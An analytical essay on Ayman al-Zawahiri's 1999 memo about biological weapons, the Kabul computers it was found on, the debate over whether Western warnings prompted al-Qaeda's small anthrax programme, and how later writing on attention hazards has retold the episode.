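# Zawahiri's 1999 memo on biological weapons as a precedent for attention hazards

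## The 1999 memo and how it became public

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, the second-in-command of al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atef, its military chief, about biological weapons. He admitted that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to ..." by repeatedly voicing concern that they were simple to produce from easily available materials. The message, which later writers usually call a memo, was found by accident at the end of 2001 on a computer that a newspaper reporter had bought in Kabul.

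People have quoted the sentence ever since as evidence that public warnings can give dangerous people ideas. Much of the vocabulary for that worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. One type he lists is the attention hazard, in which pointing to an idea raises the risk even though the idea is already public. For example, a newspaper may create an attention hazard by reporting which of a hundred well-known dangers experts fear most. A reader could have found any of the hundred in a library, but would not have known which one to look up.

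Zawahiri was an Egyptian physician, and TIME's *Public Enemy No. 2* describes him as Osama bin Laden's mentor and chief accomplice. He left Egypt in the 1980s and joined bin Laden in Afghanistan in the 1990s, according to National Review (2003). He oversaw al-Qaeda's nuclear and biological efforts (Harmouch, 2026). Atef, also an Egyptian, ran the group's military side until a US airstrike killed him in November 2001. Zawahiri later succeeded bin Laden, and the United States killed him in Afghanistan in 2022, according to WBUR's *The Bin Laden papers, and the inside story of al-Qaida's fall* (2022).

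### The published excerpt

Zawahiri begins the memo by discussing a book. He has read most of it, finds it "undoubtedly useful", and uses four lettered points to list the important facts it emphasises.

In the memo's first lettered point, Zawahiri writes that the enemy began thinking about these weapons before the First World War. The date is about right for chemical weapons, since governments at The Hague in 1899 were already signing a promise not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas. The famous sentence comes next, and it opens with a clause missing from the quotation in early press reports, "Despite their extreme danger". In context, the sentence is partly a complaint that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons for most of a century and "we" noticed them only when the enemy began to worry aloud.

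Zawahiri next claims that the destructive power of chemical and biological weapons is "no less than that of nuclear weapons". No chemical weapon comes close to that, and a biological weapon would only if a great deal went right for the attacker. He adds that a germ attack often goes undetected for days, which raises the number of victims, and that defence is very difficult, particularly against large quantities.

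Every item on the list is a reason to take the weapons seriously, and most are also reasons to want them. The memo reads as one senior man's argument to another for going ahead with a project, and the remark about attention is part of that argument.

After the list, Zawahiri writes that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way", though he also wants al-Qaeda to run its own search at the same time. The book has led him to further publications, and he attaches a list of them and suggests that Atef might find someone to obtain them. The publications were old. History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004), a blog post that quotes from the reporter's later account, dates three books Zawahiri studied to 1921, 1949 and 1964, and also mentions journal articles from the middle of the century.

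Zawahiri introduces the advice about a specialist as something "we previously discussed", so the two men had talked about the matter before 15 April 1999. Whatever first caught al-Qaeda's attention had done so earlier still. The excerpt doesn't show how much earlier, so Zawahiri could have been recalling the start of the interest weeks or years afterwards.

### The book, the weapons and the enemy

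The excerpt does not name the book. It may be one of the volumes on chemical and biological warfare that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published in the 1970s, which would fit the age of Zawahiri's reading list, but this is a guess. The book's identity matters because he presents all four lettered items as facts that it emphasises, and taken literally, that includes the remark about attention. The remark is unlikely to come from the book, since a Western reference work would not call its own side the enemy, or al-Qaeda "we". Zawahiri probably took the date from the book and added the rest himself. Even so, the remark is an aside in a set of reading notes, which is weaker evidence of why al-Qaeda wanted these weapons than a considered answer to that question would be.

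It is also uncertain which weapons Zawahiri meant. In the published part of the memo, "these weapons" has no antecedent, and later editors have added the missing words in brackets. An extract from Peter Bergen's book *The Osama bin Laden I Know*, on the website 911plus, has "[chemical and biological]", although the bracket may be the website's and not Bergen's. Other writers on bioterrorism have supplied "biological weapons" alone. The wider reading has more support. Zawahiri's reading included a book called *Chemical Warfare* as well as one called *Peace or Pestilence*, and the same computer held an outline for a project on both kinds of weapon, code-named al-Zabadi, Arabic for yogurt or curdled milk. But the item about late detection concerns a "germ attack", and the comparison with nuclear weapons makes little sense unless he meant biological weapons. Zawahiri may have shifted between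 the two meanings as he wrote. Anyone who cites the memo as evidence about biological weapons in particular is relying partly on an editor's addition.

Zawahiri refers to "the enemy" without naming a country, official, newspaper or broadcast. The version on 911plus adds "[the West]" in brackets. On 5 January 2002, within a week of the first news story, Peter Klein, a producer for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, said on American public radio that he took the enemy to be himself "and all the other reporters who cover bio-terrorism" (transcript in WNYC's *Al-Qaeda Computer*, 2002). Other writers have identified the enemy as the US defence secretary William Cohen, because of a television appearance he made in November 1997.

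The broad reading is the safest because Zawahiri uses "the enemy" one sentence earlier for whoever started thinking about these weapons before the First World War, which was neither Klein nor Cohen. He also says that the enemy expressed its concerns "repeatedly", which fits years of warnings from officials, experts and journalists better than a single broadcast. Cohen or the press may well have been among those he had in mind. But Klein's best-known work on the subject, an Emmy-winning report on how easily someone could start a smallpox epidemic, first aired in October 2000, a year and a half after the memo.

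The phrase "became aware" may be the hardest to interpret, because the English text allows two readings. Klein told his interviewer that he got chills from the idea that al-Qaeda's leaders "had never thought of biological weapons until the Western press" began saying how simple they were. On this reading, the warnings supplied the idea itself. That is a stronger claim than Zawahiri needed to make, and an odd one for a 47-year-old physician, who almost certainly knew that germ weapons existed. He credits the enemy with a particular piece of news, that the weapons were easy to make. He could have known about them for decades, assumed that only states could make them, and changed his mind when he heard otherwise. On this second reading, the warnings gave an old idea higher priority, which is what the term attention hazard describes.

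It is also unclear whom "we" refers to. It could mean al-Qaeda's leadership, the wider jihadist movement or Muslims in general. If it means Muslims in general, the claim would be a political lament about coming late to a technology, and would reveal little about where al-Qaeda got its plans.

### The Kabul computers

In late 2001, Alan Cullison, a reporter covering the war against the Taliban in Afghanistan for *The Wall Street Journal*, bought a 40-gigabyte IBM desktop and a Compaq laptop for $1,100 to replace a smashed laptop. Thieves had taken both computers from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul on 12 November, the night before the city fell to the Northern Alliance, the Taliban's Afghan opponents. ArtsJournal (2004) relays this account from an article Cullison later wrote for *The Atlantic*. The desktop contained nearly a thousand text documents going back to 1997, most of them in Arabic,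 and Zawahiri had used it more than anyone else.

The *Journal* ran its first story, by Cullison and his colleague Andrew Higgins, on 31 December 2001. On the same day, an Associated Press wire report, *Kabul computer revealed files by top al-Qaida officials* (2001), carried the main points to other papers. The weapons memo was one of many files described in Cullison and Higgins' *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years*, most of them the paperwork of an organisation that called itself "the company" and had trouble keeping its members in line.

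Accounts of the find differ. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, a summary of the *Journal*'s story, describes a single desktop sold by a looter who said he got it after a US bombing raid in November that killed several senior al-Qaeda officials. The catalogue of the journalists' association IRE describes two computers sold by a Kabul merchant. MEMRI, a Washington institute that translates Middle Eastern media, dates the discovery to October 2001, which cannot be right if the theft took place on the eve of Kabul's fall. MEMRI also treats the computer as Zawahiri's, while in another account the seller said the machines came from Atef's office.

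Most of this is the usual change in details as a good story is retold, but whose office it was affects how to interpret the memo. A copy on Atef's computer would suggest that he received it. If Zawahiri mostly used the computer, the file is good evidence that Zawahiri wrote the memo but weaker evidence that Atef read it.

The case that the files are genuine is fairly strong. Fox News reported that, according to the *Journal*, US officials had confirmed their authenticity. An intelligence official was more guarded with the Associated Press, saying that the computer appeared to have been used by al-Qaeda and declining to discuss whether the government had a copy of the hard drive. The Taipei Times (2002) carried a similar confirmation, also qualified with "apparently".

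Other evidence comes from the files themselves. In May 2001 someone spent 97 minutes typing a request for an interview with Ahmed Shah Massoud, the anti-Taliban commander, on behalf of a journalist called Karim Touzani. On 9 September two men posing as journalists killed Massoud with a hidden bomb, and one of them carried a passport in Touzani's name. A forger working in November could have picked up that name from the news. A file on the travels of an operative called Ra'uff is harder to explain as forgery. NZ Herald reported that Ra'uff had visited the same four countries, in the same order and the same month, as Richard Reid, the British convert who tried to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb on 22 December 2001. Reid's itinerary was of no interest to the public before that day. These matches support the authenticity of the hard drive as a whole. For the weapons memo in particular, the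 published evidence is that it was on the drive and that its contents fit the other papers about al-Zabadi.

The memo reached the public in two stages, and the quoted wording changed between them. In the version that Fox News took from the *Journal* in 2001, the enemy keeps expressing concern that the weapons "can be produced simply", and the quotation ends there. WNYC's presenter read out the same short form a few days later. Cullison's *Atlantic* article of September 2004 gave a much longer extract, in which the sentence continues to the "easily available materials". The attribution to Zawahiri also became more definite. Fox News described the memo as "apparently written by" him, while Bergen's later book described it simply as a letter from Zawahiri to Atef. Three years of work on the files, from which Cullison and Higgins wrote a series in 2002, may justify the change, but readers have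 not seen the reasoning.

English-language writers have not seen the whole message and quote only a translated excerpt. Some reprintings mark an omission directly after the sentence about attention, where the Bergen extract has a full stop, so it is unclear whether Zawahiri said more on the point. The original was presumably in Arabic, since both correspondents were Egyptian, and someone who read it could settle some of the open questions, such as whether the verb behind "became aware" might mean learning that a thing exists or recognizing its importance. The most likely place to find the original is the London-based Arabic newspaper *Asharq al-Awsat*, which had access to the computer, according to MEMRI. National Review described a series drawn from Zawahiri's Kabul files in a London Arabic paper in December 2002, but whether that series included the memo of 15 April 1999 still needs to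 be checked.

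## Did Western warnings start al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme?

The argument that Western warnings started the programme rests on the memo and on a television appearance by William Cohen, the US defence secretary, on 16 November 1997. On ABC's *This Week*, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna recount the episode in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US military academy at West Point.

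Milton Leitenberg, a specialist on biological weapons and a critic of American alarm about them, writes in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that the remark about the enemy in Zawahiri's memo refers to Cohen's appearance in this broadcast. He argues more broadly that from 1995 to 2000, US officials and experts grossly exaggerated how easily terrorists could make a biological weapon and how many people it would kill. He thinks these predictions also did harm because they "induced interest in BW in the wrong audiences."

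The timing fits, since Leitenberg dates the start of al-Qaeda's biological work to 1997 or 1998, within about a year of the broadcast. Cohen also raised the subject more than once, which fits Zawahiri's word "repeatedly". He addressed a conference in Georgia seven months before the broadcast (Cohen, 1997, *Terrorism, Weapons of Mass Destruction, and U.S. Strategy*), and nine days after it he discussed Iraq's chemical and biological weapons at the Pentagon (Department of Defense, 1997, *DoD News Briefing*).

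The content of Cohen's warning fits less well. He used the bag of sugar to show how little anthrax it would take to kill many people, whereas Zawahiri says he learned that the weapons were simple to make. Other warnings from the same year come closer. Leitenberg quotes a 1997 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which called chemical and biological weapons "relatively easy to obtain", at least compared with nuclear ones. He also quotes Richard Danzig, who served as Secretary of the Navy, describing biological weapons as "so potent and so cheap". If a particular American statement drew Zawahiri's attention, it is at least as likely to have been one of these as Cohen's.

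### Leitenberg's evidence for the link

Leitenberg introduces the link to Cohen with the words "Other information indicates". His endnote cites two sources for it, a "personal communication" from someone he doesn't name and a page of his own 2004 book, *The Problem of Biological Weapons*. The unnamed person may have been well placed to know, since Leitenberg had contacts in US intelligence, and a senior official might have seen interrogation reports or captured files that never became public. But the person could equally have been a colleague making a reasonable guess. Readers can't tell which, so the link to Cohen is little more than a lead.

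The second piece of evidence, a photograph of Cohen with the bag of sugar, would be stronger if it were confirmed. Pita and Gunaratna write that someone "allegedly" found it in Afghanistan. Their note also calls this an allegation and cites only Leitenberg's 2004 book. They cite Leitenberg again for the suggestion that Cohen was the enemy Zawahiri had in mind, and add their own "possibly". The photograph and the suggested link to Cohen are therefore not independent evidence, because both come through Leitenberg.

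If the photograph is real, it would show that somebody in Afghanistan had noticed the broadcast and thought a picture of it worth keeping, which is more than the memo shows. It would not show when that person got the picture. Someone already working on anthrax in 2000 would have had good reason to collect a picture of an American defence secretary frightened of anthrax.

Leitenberg later made a bigger causal claim in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (2009), writing that "severely overheated discussion" in the United States "specifically provoked" al-Qaeda's efforts, and that if terrorists ever succeed with a biological weapon, much of the blame will belong to American scaremongering. He no longer mentions Cohen and offers the memo as his evidence. He makes nearly the same claim in a book chapter, *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, where the note cites only the press articles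 that first described the memo. Blaming the general discussion is easier to defend than blaming one broadcast, but one sentence in a set of reading notes is weak evidence that the discussion "specifically provoked" al-Qaeda's efforts.

### Earlier interest in unconventional weapons

Al-Qaeda seems to have wanted some kind of unconventional weapon years before Cohen's broadcast. How much this undermines the memo depends on which weapons it wanted, since a group can spend years trying to buy uranium without thinking much about biological weapons.

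The earliest evidence comes from Sudan, where bin Laden was based in the early 1990s. Jamal al-Fadl, an early member of al-Qaeda who defected in 1996, testified at the New York trial of the men who bombed two US embassies in East Africa. The New York Review of Books printed part of the transcript in an article. Al-Fadl said that in 1993 or early 1994 he visited a site in Khartoum where al-Qaeda was helping the ruling party to make chemical weapons. He knew this only because his companions told him. They also said the weapons were for use "with regular weapons", but when a lawyer asked what that meant, he said he had no idea. He had fled after bin Laden caught him pocketing commissions, and he had a plea agreement with the prosecutors. Former members of President Clinton's National Security Council staff wrote the article. They were defending Clinton's 1998 missile strike on a Khartoum factory,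 so they had reasons to find al-Fadl convincing.

Al-Fadl also described an attempt to buy a cylinder of uranium for $1.5 million, though he didn't know whether the sale went through. Nothing in this testimony concerns biological weapons. The testimony contradicts the memo only if Zawahiri's "these weapons" included chemical ones and his "we" meant al-Qaeda as a whole. Even then, Zawahiri was leading a separate Egyptian group at the time and might not have counted a Sudanese project as his own.

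Pita and Gunaratna add that the structure al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s included a committee on weapons of mass destruction. This is harder to reconcile with the memo, since such a committee would presumably have considered biological weapons. But they cite no source for the claim, and it isn't clear that the committee existed from the beginning.

George Tenet, who ran the CIA from 1997 to 2004, gave a different origin in his memoirs. According to Pita and Gunaratna, he thought al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. This is plausible even without American warnings, because the whole world had heard that a private group had attacked a capital city with a chemical weapon. The cult had also spent several years trying and failing to make biological weapons. Tenet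 was presumably drawing on intelligence that outsiders haven't seen, but he can't be entirely right if al-Fadl was telling the truth, because al-Fadl's visit came at least a year before the Tokyo attack.

Tenet's account and Zawahiri's may also overlap. In a review of Leitenberg's 2004 book, Pearson dates widespread American concern about bioterrorism to Aum's 1995 attack in Tokyo. Aum could therefore have influenced al-Qaeda both through news of the attack and through the American officials it had frightened. Even if Cohen and everyone else who gave such warnings had kept quiet after 1995, al-Qaeda's leaders could still have read about the attack in the newspapers.

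Only one of the early items concerns biological weapons directly. In its *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report on US intelligence, the presidential WMD Commission found that American agencies had held information "since the late 1990s" that al-Qaeda members had trained in crude methods of making toxins, but "late 1990s" could mean before Cohen's broadcast or after the memo.

Midhat Mursi, an Egyptian better known as Abu Khabab, probably gave some of this training. He taught recruits about crude poisons in the Afghan camps. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen's *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) dates these courses to 1999–2001, which is too late to show that the interest came before Cohen's broadcast. Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's effort to find out what weapons al-Qaeda had, believes that its leaders took little interest in crude poisons. Even if Abu Khabab had begun experimenting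 with toxins earlier, that would be weak evidence of when Zawahiri started to think seriously about germs.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* gives Abu Khabab a larger role, saying that he and Atef set up the biological programme around 1999. It suggests frustration with a stalled nuclear programme as one possible motive. Mowatt-Larssen thinks that al-Qaeda probably wanted anthrax as another way to get the effect of a nuclear bomb. Neither offers direct evidence of this motive, though it would explain why Zawahiri compared biological and nuclear weapons in his memo.

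In a December 1998 interview, bin Laden said that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. This was a year after Cohen's broadcast, so it can't show that al-Qaeda was already interested by then. But it offers a simpler explanation of why Zawahiri was reading about such weapons in April 1999, which is that his leader had called acquiring them a duty. Mowatt-Larssen thinks the statement ensured that bin Laden's lieutenants would treat the matter as a top priority.

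Western warnings are therefore very unlikely to have given al-Qaeda its general interest in weapons of mass destruction. It is more plausible that they prompted its interest in biological weapons specifically, because no evidence that can be firmly dated before November 1997 shows al-Qaeda's leaders pursuing them.

### The programme from 1999 to 2001

Atef and Zawahiri launched al-Zabadi in May 1999, the month after the memo, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, according to Pita and Gunaratna. Al-Qaeda had once considered paying several hundred times as much for a single cylinder of uranium, if al-Fadl's figure is right.

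Within months Zawahiri was calling the early work "wasted effort and money". Leitenberg connects this complaint to an attempt to make a chemical weapon rather than to the biological work, which had hardly begun.

In June 1999 another message urged al-Qaeda to look for qualified people in educational institutions. The first specialist was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council. He travelled in Europe on al-Qaeda's money, gathering scientific papers and looking for equipment and a disease-causing strain of anthrax. US forces later found his letters to Zawahiri near Kandahar, in which he reports failing to get the strain and complains about a shortage of funds. Leitenberg, who obtained declassified copies in 2004, adds that Rauf was unwilling to do any of the lab work himself. Zawahiri grew unhappy with his results and attitude and dropped him in 2000,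 according to intelligence officers whom Pita and Gunaratna interviewed.

Al-Qaeda next turned to Jemaah Islamiyah, an allied group in Southeast Asia. Its operational leader, known as Hambali, introduced Zawahiri to Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree in biological sciences from a California university. Sufaat spent several months of 2001 at a laboratory near Kandahar. The American invasion that October forced him to leave, and he went through Karachi to Indonesia, where he tried to restart the work through a relative of Hambali's at a scientific institute, who refused. By the end of the year the Pakistani authorities had arrested Rauf and the Malaysians had arrested Sufaat. Leitenberg wrote in 2009 that there was no public sign that al-Qaeda had resumed the work.

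### The dispute over how far it got

Nobody in this dispute thinks al-Qaeda had a usable biological weapon by late 2001, but they disagree about whether it had a dangerous strain of anthrax and how seriously to take the rest of its programme.

The WMD Commission described al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme as "extensive, well-organized", and about two years old by September 2001, with several sites, two of which had commercial equipment and specially trained staff. It cited reports that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of what it called "Agent X", which most readers take to be anthrax. One counterterrorism official told the commission that intelligence agencies had "entirely missed" the scale of this work and might never have known about it without a few pieces of paper found in Afghanistan. But the commission warned that questions remained about how reliable the reports were.

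Leitenberg thinks the claim about Agent X is wrong. The papers he obtained contain no sign that al-Qaeda had any cultures, and Hambali reportedly told his interrogators that Sufaat never obtained a disease-causing strain. Leitenberg suspects that the commission relied on other, uncorroborated interrogations. He describes the work as "incompetent in the extreme" and barely past early speculation. Still, he concedes that the two equipped sites the commission reported may point to efforts he hasn't seen.

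However, the Deccan Herald reported Mowatt-Larssen's view that al-Qaeda had obtained a laboratory and deadly strains before September 2001 but apparently hadn't turned the strains into a weapon. Harmouch repeated this account in January 2026, adding that only the American invasion disrupted the work.

On the public evidence, Leitenberg has the better case about the strain. But his documents come mostly from Rauf's period, and Rauf had left before Sufaat started, so they can't show what Sufaat did in 2001. Mowatt-Larssen may know things about those months that he isn't free to publish. He may also be relying on the same doubtful interrogations as the commission.

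The answer affects how much harm the warnings could have done. Leitenberg makes the strongest claim that American alarm provoked the programme, but he also has the lowest opinion of what it achieved. If he is right on both counts, years of exaggerated warnings provoked a small, incompetent project that killed nobody. The episode is an example of a warning that nearly led to disaster only if Leitenberg is right about the cause and Mowatt-Larssen is right about the laboratory.

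### Three effects a warning might have

A public warning could have influenced al-Qaeda by giving its leaders a new idea, making a familiar one a higher priority, or persuading them that something they had thought too difficult was easy.

The evidence that Western warnings created al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons is poor. Its leaders were apparently pursuing other unconventional weapons by 1994, they had the example of Aum from 1995, and Zawahiri was a physician.

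A belief that the work was easy fits much better, since Zawahiri says he learned this from the enemy's worries. The tiny budget fits too, because people who expected a long and difficult project would be unlikely to have started with a few thousand dollars, although Leitenberg thinks the group was simply short of money.

Such a belief would also have moved biological weapons up the list, so the second and third effects probably worked together. Mowatt-Larssen argues that al-Qaeda's leaders chose weapons for their effect on a target and not for how easy they were to get, which limits how much ease can explain. The memo partly supports him, since most of its list concerns effect. But leaders who care mainly about effect still have to believe a weapon is within reach before they spend anything on it. Most likely, the warnings helped persuade Zawahiri that biological weapons were within reach,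 while bin Laden's statement, Aum's example and perhaps the stalled nuclear work were also pushing him towards them. Nobody knows whether he would have gone ahead without the warnings.

The belief that biological weapons are easy to make was false, or at least badly exaggerated. Pita and Gunaratna point out that even the American and Soviet programmes, with large teams from many disciplines, had serious failures. Much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Aum had far more money than al-Qaeda and still failed. So the warnings may have done some accidental good by drawing al-Qaeda into a project it was bad at.

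This has some merit, but not much. The project took up a little money and a handful of people, and al-Qaeda prepared the September 11 attacks during the same period. Zawahiri also didn't hold the false belief for long. In the memo he was already asking for a specialist, and when the first one disappointed him, he found another. A group that starts work because it expects an easy job can learn what it lacks from its failures. Al-Qaeda had about two years to learn before the invasion drove Sufaat out of Kandahar, and he was still trying to continue the work when he reached Indonesia.

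## How the episode entered writing on information hazards

On 31 December 2001, the day *The Wall Street Journal* ran its first story about the Kabul computer, the blog post *Giving the terrorists ideas* (Den Beste, 2001) drew a lesson from Zawahiri's memo. Den Beste quoted the sentence about the enemy from a news report and took it to mean that al-Qaeda had been reading "all the speculation in the Western Press" and picking out the good ideas. He advised that sometimes "the best thing you can do about a vulnerability is to keep quiet". He said he could think of many nasty things terrorists might do, but had no intention of revealing them.

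Zawahiri doesn't mention the press, so Den Beste had supplied his own interpretation of who the enemy was. He had also turned a report of what happened into a rule about how to behave. The rule makes sense only if al-Qaeda would not have found the idea by itself and the speculation did little to help the people defending against an attack. Den Beste considered neither condition, which is forgivable in a blog post of a few paragraphs, but much of the later writing doesn't consider them either.

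### Bostrom's account of attention

Ten years later, Bostrom (2011) gave this worry a theoretical basis. *Information Hazards* sorts harmful information partly by the form in which it spreads. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be dangerous, and so can a general idea without any details, such as the thought that nuclear fission could power a bomb. In an attention hazard, the harm comes from drawing attention to data or ideas that are already known.

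Drawing attention to a threat can do harm because there are countless ways to hurt people, and an adversary faces what Bostrom calls a "vast search task" in finding the one that best suits his goals. Defenders have to do much the same search to decide what to protect. If they then talk mostly about one threat, the adversary can use their conclusion instead of doing the search himself. Bostrom's example is a country that concentrates on defending itself against viral attacks, which suggests to its enemies that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemical weapons. An attacker therefore gains more from listening to defenders as they get better at identifying their worst weaknesses.

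This closely fits Zawahiri's remark about an enemy "repeatedly expressing concerns." Cullison had published his long extract from the memo seven years earlier, but Bostrom doesn't mention al-Qaeda anywhere in the article or its references. The viral example is hypothetical, and Bostrom says he isn't trying to work out how common or serious such harms are. His article explains how a warning could help an enemy but provides no evidence that one did.

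The episode does not fully fit Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information. He explicitly sets aside the harm that false information can do. The warnings Zawahiri describes exaggerated how simple the weapons were to produce, so al-Qaeda may have responded to misinformation as much as to attention.

The difference matters for public warnings, because a speaker has some reason to keep quiet if a true warning might inspire terrorists, but can give a more accurate warning if the problem is exaggeration. An official in 1997 who had explained how often the American and Soviet programmes failed might have put Zawahiri off. Bostrom makes a similar point about other kinds of hazard, writing that the danger sometimes lies in partial information and that the best response may be to provide more.

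He is also much less keen on silence than Den Beste. He argues that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. In many cases he thinks the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it didn't exist, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater.

### The clause in Lewis and colleagues

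In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (*Risk Analysis*, 2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues applied Bostrom's concept to biology and used al-Qaeda as an example. Later writers on the subject often recommend the article. It mentions the episode in a single clause: "U.S. concern over bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to commence its own bioterror program". The article does not quote the memo or use the term "attention hazard".

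Each part of that clause goes a little beyond what Zawahiri wrote. It names the United States, where he blamed an unnamed enemy, and it describes the start of a programme, where he said only that "we" became aware of the weapons. "Prompted" is defensible if it means that American concern was one influence among several, since al-Zabadi did begin the month after the memo. But a reader who knows the episode only from this clause would not learn about the other influences, such as bin Laden's 1998 statement and Aum's attack in Tokyo.

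Lewis and colleagues' source for the claim is Lawrence Wright's profile "The Man Behind Bin Laden", which *The New Yorker* published in September 2002, two years before Cullison's long extract appeared. By 2018 Cullison's article would have been a better citation, because it lets readers compare the word "prompted" with Zawahiri's own words.

Lewis and colleagues object to treating hazardous information as a simple choice between openness and secrecy, because either can backfire. The clause about al-Qaeda is one of their examples of openness backfiring. A government that says it is worried about bioterrorism appears to reveal nothing, but the statement may still have bad effects later.

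They then describe how secrecy can slow the response to an emergency, make well-meaning people more likely to misuse something by accident, and leave defenders less able to respond. Trying to suppress information late may be worst of all, because a public dispute over whether to release it also reveals to bad actors which approaches the experts fear. The article's three detailed case studies all concern laboratory research and don't depend on al-Qaeda, so the argument would hold even if the clause about al-Qaeda were wrong.

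Their distinction between kinds of adversary is more useful for judging the episode. If defenders expect a few highly sophisticated adversaries, they can share easily discovered information widely, because those adversaries probably have it already or soon will. If they expect many unsophisticated adversaries, publicising even an easy insight can be risky, because many of them would never have reached it alone.

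Al-Qaeda falls between these descriptions. It was a single, patient organisation with a physician among its leaders, but it knew so little microbiology that it had to look for a specialist. The idea of biological weapons was certainly easy to find, as Zawahiri's decades-old reading list shows. By his own account, though, his side had overlooked it or failed to take it seriously until the enemy publicly expressed alarm. That puts al-Qaeda closer to the unsophisticated group, for whom publicity matters. But the programme later struggled because it lacked skill and, by Leitenberg's account, a suitable strain, neither of which public alarm supplied.

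### Japan and the Geneva Protocol

Lewis and colleagues pair the al-Qaeda case with a much larger one, Japan's biological weapons program. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Lewis and colleagues write that Western powers, by publicly renouncing biological weapons, informed Japan that they thought such weapons were useful, which inspired Japan to develop and use its own. If they are right, the consequences were far worse than anything that followed from the memo. Japan's attacks in China were the most extensive use of biological weapons on record and account for almost all known deaths from biological warfare, most of them among Chinese civilians.

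*Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, a page by Pacific Atrocities Education, gives a fuller version of the story. It concerns Ishii Shiro, the army doctor who later led Unit 731, the centre of the Japanese programme. Ishii reasoned that if the whole world was willing to outlaw a weapon, it might be valuable to a country that wanted to expand. He also argued that bacteria would cost less to produce than other weapons, and in 1928 he began a long tour abroad to collect research on the subject.

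The case has much the same weakness as the memo. Ishii needed the support of his superiors, and the treaty was a useful argument for a programme he may already have wanted. His point about cost didn't depend on the treaty. German agents had also used biological sabotage during the First World War, so a doctor interested in the subject had an example to study before the treaty existed. The treaty could well have encouraged him without being the reason Japan had a programme.

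Lewis and colleagues cite Carus (2017), *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, for the Japanese case. Carus reviews which countries had offensive programmes and what those programmes were like, and stresses how hard it is to get reliable information about such secret work from the limited public evidence. It is usually even harder to establish why a government started a programme than whether it had one, so "inspired" deserves at least as much caution as "prompted".

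The two cases also differ in that American officials in the 1990s talked about how easy the weapons were to make, whereas the Geneva Protocol suggested only that they were worth banning. An enemy could draw Ishii's inference from almost any serious response to a danger, because a treaty, a defence budget or a suspicious silence can each suggest that a weapon is valuable. If so, keeping quiet isn't obviously safer than speaking, and the Japanese case supports Den Beste's advice less than it seems to. Few people would conclude from that case that governments should have left biological weapons legal.

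### How later writers retell the episode

Popular writing on existential risk has since presented the two cases together, as plain statements of cause and effect. Not everyone who draws on Lewis and colleagues uses them. In "Bioinfohazards", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish recommend the article and discuss attention hazards by name, but they never mention al-Qaeda, even in their section on bad actors who get an idea they didn't previously have. The only example in that section is invented: terrorists read a researcher's paper about the weak points of an imaginary country. The omission is noticeable because they label real examples as real elsewhere in the post, but it may only mean that they hadn't come across the memo.

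The memo is much more prominent in Bakerlee and Alexanian's *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*. The guidance is for people new to the field, and Will Saunter adapted it in 2024 for a course run by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. The episode is its first example of how information can cause harm. According to the guidance, Zawahiri wrote in an email that al-Qaeda noticed biological weapons and "began pursuing" them only after the enemy worried about them publicly.

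Bakerlee and Alexanian added the words "began pursuing". In the extract on 911plus, Zawahiri says only that "we" became aware of the weapons, which could have happened years before anyone decided to act. Bakerlee and Alexanian put the added words outside their quotation marks and link to Cullison's article, so a careful reader can find the difference. But most people on an introductory course would reasonably assume that Zawahiri said both things.

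This change is more serious than the one Lewis and colleagues made, and more serious than Leitenberg's claim that American discussion "specifically provoked" the programme. Those are the writers' own inferences about a cause, and readers can disagree with them. Bakerlee and Alexanian attribute the inference to Zawahiri himself, which makes it look like his own admission.

The memo may be popular partly because it is safe to discuss. Bakerlee and Alexanian advise newcomers to stick to well-known historical examples where they can and not to invent new threats. A sentence from 1999 about an unsuccessful programme fits that advice well, since it illustrates the danger of talking about weapons but contains no useful information about them.

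### Counting the defenders

Bakerlee and Alexanian also try to quantify the harm of early disclosure, using an example they admit is contrived. They imagine a new weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and that other people will discover and discuss widely in ten years. Publishing it today would therefore increase the period of exposure by half, from 20 years to 30. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk.

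That looks like a slip. If the design accounts for 5% of the risk, increasing that share by half raises the total risk by 2.5%, so a risk of 10% would become 10.25%. The more important problem is that nobody in the example uses the ten extra years to prepare. Bakerlee and Alexanian discuss the benefits of disclosure separately and expect that they will often be small. They point out that biological weaknesses are much harder to fix than software bugs, and that the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air and adaptable vaccines, may be the same whatever the threat. Both are good points, but a decision about whether to warn people has to weigh the defences as well as the risk.

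Suppose, using invented numbers, that four groups are attempting an attack and each has a 2% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 4 × 0.02, or 0.08. A public warning then draws in two more groups, which raises the expected number to 0.12 if nothing else changes. But the warning also prompts better defences. If these cut each group's chance of success by more than a third, to below about 1.33% (0.08 ÷ 6), the warning has reduced the expected number of successful attacks.

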